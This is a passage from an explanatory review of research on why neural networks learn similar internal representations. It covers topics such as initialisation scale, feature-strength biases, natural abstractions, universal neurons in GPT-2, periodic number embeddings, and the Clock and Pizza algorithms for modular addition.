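They also trained a five-layer network on images of a blurry spot, with a signal indicating whether to report its horizontal or vertical position. With small starting weights, the network kept the position it had to report and lost most of the information about the other, while with large starting weights it kept both. The task and architecture were the same, so whether the hidden layer represented the irrelevant position depended on the scale of the starting weights.

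The theory is less successful when its assumptions don't hold. In one test, networks had to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on, which gives four possible examples, in two pairs with matching outputs. A 20-layer network merged the representations within each pair, as predicted, but a two-layer network did so for only one pair. On MNIST, the predicted and actual distances between 100 digits had a correlation of 0.703, which fell to 0.512 when the researchers left out comparisons between images of the same digit. They see no clear way to extend a theory of two examples to large datasets, where many other representations affect each one.

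Small starting weights and noisy steps can lead to different representations. For the copying network whose first input is multiplied by 4, van Rossem and Saxe's formula for small starting weights gives hidden activations in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as weight decay, whereas the extra term from noisy steps weights the inputs equally. Small starting weights can help explain why copies trained on the same data agree, but they don't make networks agree when their inputs are scaled differently.

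### Equally useful features with unequal strength

An optimiser's biases can also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several independent features of an input, each through its own output. The features therefore had the same computational role, but some were harder to compute.

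In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, meaning that the activations differed much more between its two values than between those of the hard feature. When the researchers plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variance, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

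The task doesn't require networks to represent the easy feature more strongly than the hard one, because larger output weights could compensate for a weaker feature. The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. That feature hardly needs learning, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. To test the effect of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature until the networks had learned it, then introduced the easy one. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

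The measure itself may explain some of the remaining gap. A network can work out whether a sum is odd in many ways, and it may represent intermediate steps that the measure misses. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance due to any combination of the relevant entries. With this broader count, the gap vanished if the network had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained if it had learned both features together. Learning order therefore affects the network's representations even when the final behaviour is the same.

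Features present in half of the training examples also accounted for more variance than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a feature that is nearly always absent varies less. If the activations with and without a feature are the same distance apart in both cases, a feature present half the time produces 2.8 times as much variance as one present a tenth of the time.

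The preference for easy features is common but not a fixed property of gradient descent. It appeared with every optimiser the researchers tried, as long as they didn't use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training. With moderate dropout, Adam eventually produced a slight preference for the hard feature. Architecture could also reverse this preference. In one set of experiments with artificial images, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while residual networks, which have connections that skip over layers, favoured shape. Colour was the easiest feature for both to learn.

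These results make comparisons between whole representations harder to interpret. Two networks may get a high CKA score mainly because both represent the same easy features strongly. We could then infer little from the score about whether they share the harder features that the task needs just as much.

### The same picture from two kinds of search

Learning order may also explain much of the difference between the two skull-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues compared. The evolved network was converted from its original wiring to a layered architecture. The trained network had that same architecture and drew the same picture, so neither the final architecture nor the output explains their internal differences. The two networks had reached the picture in very different ways.

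On Picbreeder, the website that produced the evolved network, users looked at 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical early, between about the 20th and 36th steps, and looked something like a face before they looked like a skull. Later networks inherited this symmetry and built on it, so changing a single weight could widen the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact. The trained network had the finished skull as its target. Its hidden neurons did not represent the two sides symmetrically at any stage before the output, and changing one of its weights usually distorted the picture.

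The evolved network and the one trained by gradient descent were produced in ways that differ in several respects. The evolved network grew from a small one, while gradient descent started with a full set of random weights. People also guided the evolution, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that people tend to find symmetry attractive. Users may have selected networks with orderly internals, without seeing those internals, by choosing pictures whose offspring remained interesting.

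Some evidence suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave the same evolutionary method finished Picbreeder images as explicit targets, with no people to guide it. The resulting networks needed considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues treat this as a hint of the same disorder, although a larger network isn't necessarily less orderly. A more direct test would train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, one after another. If it developed symmetrical components, the order of the targets would be the more likely cause. Otherwise, the optimiser or the gradual growth of the evolved network would become a stronger candidate.

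## The case that function selects recurring features

The case for selection is that difficult tasks come close to having only one good solution. If a task could be done well in just one way, every network that succeeded at it would have to work that way, however engineers had trained it. The optimiser can affect which good solution a network learns only if there are several.

### Harder tasks have fewer solutions

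Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call this the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They compare telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background with sorting ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories. A network could tell the shapes apart in many ways, such as by counting corners or measuring areas. Few of these would help it sort the photographs, which requires recognising a dog from any angle and at any distance.

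Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so there can't be more of them. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that this definition makes the principle a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. Neuroscientists who want networks that resemble brains should train them on realistic, difficult tasks, because a simplified task may have many solutions that no brain uses.

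Having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them more alike, though. Suppose we could place solutions along a line according to how they work, and the solutions to an easy task were at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. A random pair would be 4.4 apart on average. If only the solutions at 0 and 10 could also do a harder task, the remaining pair would be 10 apart.

A hard task also leaves a network some freedom in how it arranges its activations, because the reshaping that Braun and colleagues described in linear networks is possible whatever the task. Cao and Yamins claim only that successful systems will be similar in ways that matter for the task. They compare these systems to fins, which evolved in several lineages and are alike in ways related to swimming but differ in other details. The principle is therefore a better guide to what information networks represent than to how they represent it.

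Whether a task is hard enough to force similarity is an empirical question. Cao and Yamins argue that object recognition is hard enough. Networks trained only to recognise objects, without any brain recordings, can predict the activity of neurons in several visual areas of a monkey's brain. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that correspond to other brain areas all predicted it less well. Cao and Yamins argue that the trained networks' success would be a remarkable coincidence if the networks and the brain didn't share important functional features.

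More recent findings complicate the argument. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with very different architectures and training now match brain activity about equally well, especially when researchers allow a flexible mapping from model to brain. The models may all have found the same solution, or the comparison may be too lenient to tell them apart. Models that perform better also don't always match the brain more closely, although they should if harder tasks leave fewer solutions and the brain's is among them.

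### Three reasons for convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge. One of them, the multitask scaling hypothesis, is based on the contravariance principle. Every task and every training example rules out some representations. If each task independently ruled out half of them, ten tasks would leave about one in a thousand. Real tasks overlap, so ten similar ones might rule out little more than one does. Predicting the next word is in effect many tasks, because the answer may depend on grammar, arithmetic or geography. This is an argument from function, since a network without a suitable representation would have a higher loss.

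Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to converge. A small network may be unable to represent the best solution, so different small networks end up with different approximations, while larger ones can all reach the best solution. This argument combines function with architecture. Making networks larger removes a constraint, but they then converge only if the task has a single best representation, which Huh and colleagues assume. For simple tasks, Cao and Yamins instead recommend a network just large enough for the task, because limited size can also rule out alternatives.

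Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which might make them less alike. Huh and colleagues therefore add the simplicity bias hypothesis, that networks tend towards simple fits, and more strongly as they grow. Weight decay and dropout may contribute to this bias, but Huh and colleagues argue that it exists without them. By the definitions used here, the bias is a constraint of training, because it selects among solutions that fit the data equally well.

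Only the multitask argument is purely functional. Networks could therefore converge as Huh and colleagues expect even if many different solutions could perform the tasks, and we can't tell from their measurements how much of the convergence is due to selection. They also mention that models may be alike partly because people made similar choices outside the training process. Researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware.

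The functional argument applies only to systems that do many tasks. A program that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do best with shortcuts that would be useless for other tasks.

### Natural abstractions and selection theorems

These arguments give reasons to expect shared representations, but they don't identify which features networks should share. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an answer called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have little effect on anything far away, and a few summary quantities carry nearly all the information that matters there. For example, the energy, volume and number of molecules of a box of gas are enough for most predictions about it. Wentworth's hypothesis is that the world is full of such summaries, that human concepts largely correspond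 to them, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

Part of this has a mathematical proof. Suppose we divide some data into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A summary $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know $\Lambda$, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- We can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

If the data are two long series of tosses of the same coin, the coin's bias nearly meets both conditions. Either series gives a good estimate of the bias, and once we know it, one series doesn't help us predict the other.

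Now suppose that two systems agree on the statistics of the data but use different natural latents, $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. By the second condition, there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that

$$\Lambda_B = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

By the first condition, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know $\Lambda_A$, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent too. These two quantities are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they don't vary. So $\Lambda_A$ determines $\Lambda_B$. By the same argument, $\Lambda_B$ determines $\Lambda_A$, so the two summaries carry the same information. Versions of the theorem also cover summaries that meet the conditions only approximately.

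The theorem gives a precise reason why systems with different architectures could share a concept, but it assumes that both systems use natural latents. It doesn't establish how common natural latents are in the world or whether gradient descent produces networks that represent them, so those parts of the hypothesis are still conjecture.

Wentworth's selection theorems programme is an attempt to connect such structures to training. A selection theorem would establish what internal structure a broad class of environments favours. Researchers who found a filter in one network could then identify the property of the data that favoured it and use that property to predict a corresponding structure in another network, even one with a different architecture. When Wentworth described this use, he acknowledged that the necessary theorems were still missing.

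### A proof for networks that do several tasks

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a result of this kind for one family of tasks, though not as part of Wentworth's programme. In the paper's set-up, the world has a hidden state made up of $D$ numbers. A network receives noisy measurements of this state, scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information, and has to answer several yes-or-no questions. Each answer depends on which side of a straight boundary the state is on. If the state were two numbers, the amounts of food and water at some place, one question might be whether there is more food than water.

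A network that does this as well as possible gives the correct probability of "yes" for each question. That probability depends on how far the best estimate of the hidden state, $\mu$, is from the boundary:

$$\hat{Y}_i = \Phi\left(\frac{c_i \cdot \mu - b_i}{\sigma/\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to boundary $i$, $b_i$ sets the boundary's position, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $t$ is the number of measurements. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a distance into a probability.

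We can also recover the estimate from the answers. Suppose $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$ is 0.1, one question is whether the first number is above 0, and another is whether the second number is above 0. If the network's answers are 84% and 50%, the estimate must be 0.1 above the first boundary and exactly on the second, so $\mu = (0.1, 0)$. In general, $D$ questions are enough if their boundaries face in sufficiently different directions. The network computes its answers from its internal state, so that state must also contain the estimate.

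The proof requires noise because without it, the correct probabilities would all be 0 or 100%. They would show which side of each boundary the state was on, but not how far it was from the boundary.

This is a clear case of selection, because no network without this information could have the lowest possible loss, whatever its architecture or optimiser. With a typical output function, the estimate is approximately a weighted sum of the activations, so the hidden numbers correspond to directions. But the theorem applies to the activations from which the network directly computes its answers, and implies little about earlier layers. Those activations may also contain other information.

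Vafidis and colleagues also prove that the directions become nearly perpendicular when there are many more questions than hidden numbers and the boundaries are random. The loss alone doesn't guarantee this in every hidden layer. The proof treats the internal state as the list of scores that the output function turns into probabilities. If another weight matrix comes between a hidden layer and those scores, an invertible matrix can tilt that layer's directions without changing any answer.

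In experiments, recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one time step to the next, represented the hidden numbers as directions once there were at least as many tasks as hidden numbers. The directions became perpendicular with more tasks. In transformers, they were already perpendicular with the smaller number of tasks, so the tasks alone can't explain why the directions are perpendicular.

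### Removing the neurons that recur

Nobody has a comparable theorem for a full language model, so researchers have to rely on experiments. If features recur because they are useful, removing recurring features should do more damage than removing others. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports a test of this on five copies of the small GPT-2, each trained from a different seed. The researchers ran 5 million tokens through the copies at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. By Gurnee and colleagues' criterion, 4.74%, 5.56% and 5.71% of neurons were universal at those steps, respectively.

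They then set the outputs of all the universal neurons to zero and measured how much the loss rose and the next-token probabilities changed. The predictions changed substantially, and removing the universal neurons in the first layer did by far the most damage. As a control, the researchers removed all the other neurons, about 95% of the total, and the predictions changed very little. The pattern was the same when they changed the correlation threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, where about 11% of neurons counted as universal at the last point, or to 0.6, where about 2% did. The paper shows the amount of damage only in graphs.

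If these results are right, about a twentieth of the neurons matter more than all the others together. This favours selection, because if neurons recurred for reasons unrelated to their use, we'd have no reason to expect them to matter more. But the control result is extreme enough to need replication, since it implies that GPT-2 could lose almost all of its non-universal neurons with little harm. A better control would remove an equal number of non-universal neurons from the same layers, with outputs of similar size, because removing a neuron with large outputs may do more damage whatever the neuron represents.

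The rest of the model may also have adapted to the universal neurons, which were already nearly as common at 100,000 steps as later in training. A better test of whether the model needs them would be to prevent them from forming, as Chowers and Weiss did with the usual first-layer filters.

### Changing the training objective

If function selects features, networks trained for different purposes should develop different ones, even with the same architecture and data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 existing vision models on 23 image collections. Thirty had learned to classify labelled images, 20 had learned from unlabelled images, and 14 had learned to match images with text.

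For each collection, the researchers computed CKA between every pair of models, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The correlation between collections averaged 0.756. It was highest for pairs of models trained without labels, and lowest for pairs that combined an image-text model with one trained on labels. Architecture and size made less difference. A high correlation means that the pattern of similarities is consistent, not that the models are alike. The image-text models, for example, were the most similar to one another, but their similarities were less consistent.

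These models differed in more than their objectives. Every model trained on the largest collections was an image-text model, and none of the image-text models had been trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with six reference models, one for each combination of three objectives and two architectures. The objective still mattered most, which makes architecture an unlikely explanation, but this check didn't control for training data. In a separate comparison with the objective and architectures fixed, networks trained on photographs of places had more consistent similarities than those trained on ImageNet, so the data matters too.

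Mahner and colleagues' 25 networks are better evidence for an effect of the objective, because only their tasks differed. But Huh and colleagues cite a finding that networks trained with labels can be stitched together with networks trained without them. To stitch two networks, researchers join the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a simple learned transformation, then test whether the combination still works. It can work even if the two networks arrange the same information differently. The training objective may therefore change the geometry of a representation more than the information that later layers can use.

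Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models that perform well have similar representations. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and compared the classifiers' accuracies. On collections with a single subject, such as flowers or pets, they found no pairs of models that both did well but had dissimilar representations, though they found many such pairs on ImageNet.

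This is awkward for the contravariance principle, because Cao and Yamins's own example of a demanding task was sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs contain many clues, such as the background, so models can succeed by different strategies, while telling similar flowers apart depends on a few details. A system that can classify ImageNet can't necessarily identify flowers, so neither task is harder by the formal definition, and the result doesn't contradict the principle. But it shows that having many categories isn't enough to make successful models alike.

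### Overlapping needs instead of one best solution

Bosch and colleagues propose that systems become alike only to the extent that they develop under similar conditions. They call this the Umwelt representation hypothesis, after a term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers invisible to people, but it can't see red. An animal's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, and a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective.

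Bosch and colleagues argue that the Platonic representation hypothesis treats one representation of the world as the best and any departure from it as error or noise. In their view, different representations can each be best for different purposes. A network that identifies dog breeds needs different image features from one that finds tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world. They expect systems with overlapping needs to form clusters with similar representations. Today's vision models may be one such cluster, since they mostly learn from photographs that people took, and many learn to sort them into categories that people named.

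The Umwelt hypothesis is only partly a functional explanation. Two networks that identify flowers may both represent colour because it helps them distinguish species, which is selection for function. If both are convolutional, each also looks for the same patterns at every position in a picture, but their architecture requires this whether or not it helps with the task. Engineers may have chosen that architecture because it performs well, but the training loss did not select it. The hypothesis attributes both similarities to shared conditions, so evidence for it doesn't show whether function or a constraint of training is responsible.

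Bosch and colleagues point to systematic differences between systems as evidence against a single best representation. For instance, most vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. They also cite differences between networks trained from different random starting weights, but these don't support their account. Two networks with the same architecture, data and objective have the same Umwelt by this definition, so their differences can't be adaptations to different needs. A simpler explanation would be that several solutions work equally well.

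Bosch and colleagues recommend studying models further from human conditions, including models of smell and echolocation, to find where the similarity ends. By varying the task and the architecture separately in such experiments, researchers could also find out which of the two the similarity depends on.

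## Periodic number features, where the causes have been separated

A language model stores a list of values, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, including numbers such as "7" and "482". The number embeddings contain patterns that repeat across the numbers. A pattern with period 10, for example, has the same value at 7, 17 and 27. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, investigated where such patterns come from by changing the training text, architecture, optimiser and task separately. Few other recurring features have had each possible cause tested in this way.

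### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

Fourier analysis breaks a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for the $N = 1000$ numbers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the vocabulary of Llama 3. The strength of the wave with period $T$ is the squared length of

$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

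The exponential completes a circle once every $T$ numbers. If the embeddings repeat with the same period, the terms add up, and otherwise they mostly cancel. A spike is a period whose wave is much stronger than the waves at neighbouring periods.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that had learned from ordinary text. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other architectures, such as Mamba, and older word embedding models. The spikes appeared even without a model, when they replaced each number's embedding with the number's count in the training text. This is presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207.

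### Why a spike is not enough

If a model represents the last digit of a number, a simple classifier should be able to recover that digit from the embedding. The last digit is the remainder when we divide by 10, written $n \bmod 10$, and $n \bmod 2$ shows whether a number is odd or even. Fu and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict these remainders. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

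$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A probe that gets the last digit right 55% of the time has a $\kappa$ of 0.5, or 50 on the percentage scale used below, where guessing at chance scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100.

The researchers proved that a spike is necessary for a good score but doesn't guarantee one. Their proof uses embeddings that consist of a single value:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

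For period 10, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the other digits, so 37 has $r = 7$ and $m = 3$. The table shows two choices of $A$ and $B$.

| Number | Embedding with $A=10$, $B=1$ | Embedding with $A=10$, $B=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 17 | 71 | 170 |
| 18 | 81 | 180 |
| 27 | 72 | 270 |
| 28 | 82 | 280 |

In the middle column, the numbers below 100 that end in 7 are placed between 70 and 79, and those that end in 8 are placed between 80 and 89. A linear probe can separate all ten groups perfectly. In the right-hand column, the numbers are in their usual order, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so it gets at most 19 of the 100 numbers right.

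Yet the spikes are equally strong in both columns. The total strength of the waves that repeat every ten numbers, including those with periods 5 and 2, depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are. In both columns, the averages of neighbouring groups are exactly 10 apart. If all the averages were the same, there would be no spike, and the best-fitting logistic regression, the kind of probe the researchers used, would give the embedding no weight.

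The same principle applies to real embeddings, which have many dimensions. The probe needs a direction along which the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group, and the spikes don't measure that spread.

### Changing the training text

To find out what the last-digit groups depend on, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text. They either altered the numbers in the text or limited which tokens the model could see together. The table gives the probe scores for the last digit.

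| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Pieces of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Pieces of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No two numbers visible together | 45.0 |
| Pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
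| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws in the last row followed each number's overall frequency, so common numbers stayed common but no longer had a connection with the surrounding text. The spikes were nearly the same in every row, so frequencies alone are enough to produce them. The last-digit groups need information from context.

That information comes from more than one source. Swapping the numbers keeps realistic sequences of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words, while isolating them keeps that connection but breaks up the sequences. In both cases the probe still did better than chance, but much worse than with the original text. The circle of months also depended partly on other words.

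With the original text, $\kappa$ was 96.1 for whether a number was odd or even, 63.5 for its remainder after division by 5, and near zero for its remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. The last digit of a decimal number determines its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 but gives no information about its remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9.

Eight published models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights all scored above 98 for 2, 5 and 10, but their scores for 3 varied widely. GPT-2 was at chance, a version of Llama with 3.2 billion weights scored 73.7, and a slightly smaller Mamba model scored 99.4. Only DeepSeek-V3, the largest, did well for 7. Strong universality therefore looks plausible for a few remainders, but not for all the remainders a model can learn.

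### Changing the architecture and optimiser

The researchers then kept the text fixed and trained four architectures. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent recurrent designs, and the LSTM is a much older one. AdamW is a common version of Adam with weight decay, and Muon is a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole.

| Architecture | $\kappa$ with Muon | $\kappa$ with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
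| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

All four architectures developed the spikes. The LSTM's spikes were even stronger than the transformer's, but a probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings at all. The LSTM's spikes closely resembled those in the raw frequencies of the numbers, so its embeddings may capture little about numbers beyond how common they are.

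The variance inside the LSTM's last-digit groups was 8,569 times larger in the widest direction than in the narrowest. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip layers, this ratio fell to 1,048. The probe score rose to 85 for odd and even and to 39 for the last digit. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. The loss and the text were the same throughout, so the architecture must affect whether the groups become separable. The groups could still be useful, since an LSTM without residual connections might be unable to learn a feature even if it is useful.

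The optimiser mattered less, and neither Muon nor AdamW was best for every architecture. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, so much of the difference between the optimisers probably came from how the other layers learned.

### Learning addition

Predicting numbers in ordinary text seldom requires a model to calculate. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition, which does. When the numbers had up to nine digits, Muon and AdamW both produced the same spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10. When the numbers had up to three digits and the sums were at most 999, the results depended on the optimiser and the random seed. Muon produced spikes at unrelated periods. With AdamW, the model eventually answered new sums correctly with one seed but never did with the other. The probes stayed near chance.

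The difference arises because the vocabulary splits long numbers into chunks of three digits. To add 123,789 and 456,456, a model must compute the last chunk of the answer from 789 + 456 = 1,245. The correct token is 245, with 1 carried to the next chunk, so the model must treat 1,245 and 245 as equivalent. A pattern with period 10 does this automatically because both numbers end in 5, whereas a pattern with period 7 separates them because they leave remainders of 6 and 0.

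Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so patterns whose periods divide 1,000 suit this task. The models also use the same embeddings to read tokens and to score possible answers, so the task affects the embeddings directly. In the three-digit task, by contrast, no sum exceeds 999, so the model never has to treat two different totals as the same.

A further comparison used six-digit sums with two vocabularies. The spikes and separable groups appeared when the vocabulary split numbers into chunks of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. This is good evidence that the vocabulary matters, although each number also appears less often in training with the larger vocabulary. Rarity can't explain the three-digit result, because those models went through their roughly 500,000 sums about 1,000 times.

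This is selection for function, but the way engineers divide numbers into tokens determines which function the network needs, so the same addition problem can require modular arithmetic in one model and not in another.

The number base also matters. When networks were trained on six-digit sums in base 10, probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they could recover those for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes failed.

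Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 2 and 5 have no common factor, a number's remainders for 2 and 5 together determine its last digit in base 10. A network can therefore split the problem into two smaller ones. The same is true of 3 and 5 in base 15, but 16 has no such split. This account fits all three bases, but it doesn't fully explain why the base-16 model lacked a feature for odd and even, because in any base, whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd. Experiments with more bases could show whether the features depend on a split being possible.

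### Whether the spikes have a function

A model can have strong spikes without being able to separate numbers by their last digit, so the spikes might have no function. They could be a by-product of representing how common each number is.

The experiment with random draws shows why frequency itself is useful. When the next token is a number drawn at random, a model can't do better than to assign each number its overall probability $p_n$. These models score a possible next token by multiplying its embedding with the final activations $h$, and the best scores are

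$$h \cdot e(n) = \log p_n + \text{constant}$$

The embeddings then have to vary along the direction $h$ as the log frequencies do. If round numbers are more common, the embeddings will contain a pattern with period 10, even though nothing in the model uses the last digit.

Suppose numbers ending in 0 were twice as common as those with any other last digit. A model that matched these frequencies would have an average loss about 0.03 lower per predicted number than one that treated all ten digits as equally likely. This gain is small, but a model trained on billions of tokens can learn the difference in frequency. On this reading, training selects for a representation of how common each number is, and the spikes are a by-product.

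Fu and colleagues did not test whether representing frequency lowers the loss. All their altered texts kept roughly the same frequencies, so the experiments show that frequencies are sufficient for spikes but not that they are necessary. Common tokens may also have different embeddings simply because they receive more updates. A better test would be to train a model on text in which every number is equally common, and separately to measure the loss after removing the frequency pattern from a normal model's embeddings.

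Further training on addition gave more evidence that the separable groups are useful. The researchers trained two of their language models on six- and nine-digit addition, and the one that had first learned from the original text improved much faster than the one that had learned from randomly drawn numbers. Both had spikes, so spikes alone were not enough to make addition easy to learn. But the first model had also learned much else about how people use numbers, so we can't attribute its whole advantage to the last-digit groups.

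### Two ways to add on a circle

Small networks trained only on modular addition are easier to analyse in full. They receive two whole numbers below some number $p$ and must output the remainder when the sum is divided by $p$. With $p = 12$, this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. Many of these networks place the numbers around circles:

$$e(n) \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{p},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k n}{p}\right)$$

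The frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers go round the circle between 0 and $p$. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that use these circles. The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, adds the two numbers' angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles total 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply activations, which attention makes possible.

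The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre of the circle at 15°, half the angle of the answer. The midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 2 and 11 lie on the same line, because those pairs also add up to 1. The line therefore identifies the answer, and a network can find it with averages and absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily.

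The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero when the two points are opposite each other on the circle, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a Pizza network with $p = 59$, one circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs and three circles for 91.4%, while the full network made no errors.

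Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, from fixed attention weights to the usual learned ones. Among the networks with circles, those with little learned attention mostly used the Pizza algorithm, and those with more used Clock. In wider networks, the change from Pizza to Clock occurred at a higher level of attention. All the networks in this comparison got every test sum right, so the task allows both algorithms and the architecture affects which one develops. This looks like a constraint of training. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal loss, and each algorithm might achieve the lower loss in the architecture where it is common.

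Circles were not universal either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues among others, but only 34.31% of Zhong's successful one-layer networks counted as circular. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. A strict definition may explain part of the discrepancy, since it required the four main directions of the embeddings to be almost pure waves. But some of the remaining networks had clearly different shapes, such as lines or curves in three dimensions.

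### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They analysed all the neurons with the same frequency together, including in trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer after attention, the input pairs formed a flat disc in both types of network, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variance. In a true Clock network the pairs would have lain around a circle, so the researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in practice.

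Some differences remain. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. Their measure was 0.17 for the example Pizza network and 0.85 for the example Clock network, so the networks may start from the same geometry but use it differently. Architecture can also change the geometry. In a network that kept the two embeddings separate instead of adding them, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface), which needs four directions. The disc is a projection of this torus, so they treat both as members of one family.

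In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose more generally that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. With the exact theorem, a number below 91 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. Each remainder leaves a short list of possible answers, and only one number is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency instead favours a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. A wrong answer close to the correct one on one circle is usually further away on another, so several frequencies together can single out the correct answer.

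In the theory, the score of candidate $c$ is a sum over $m$ frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$:

$$h(c) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(c-a-b)}{p}$$

With $m$ frequencies, the correct answer always scores $m$. When $p = 59$ and the only frequency is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.99, almost as much as the correct one. Adding frequency 17 lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.76, while the correct answer scores 2. But an answer that is off by 7 still scores 1.73, so a clear difference requires more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of $p$. The number of frequencies in networks with learned embeddings or more than one hidden layer followed this pattern closely.

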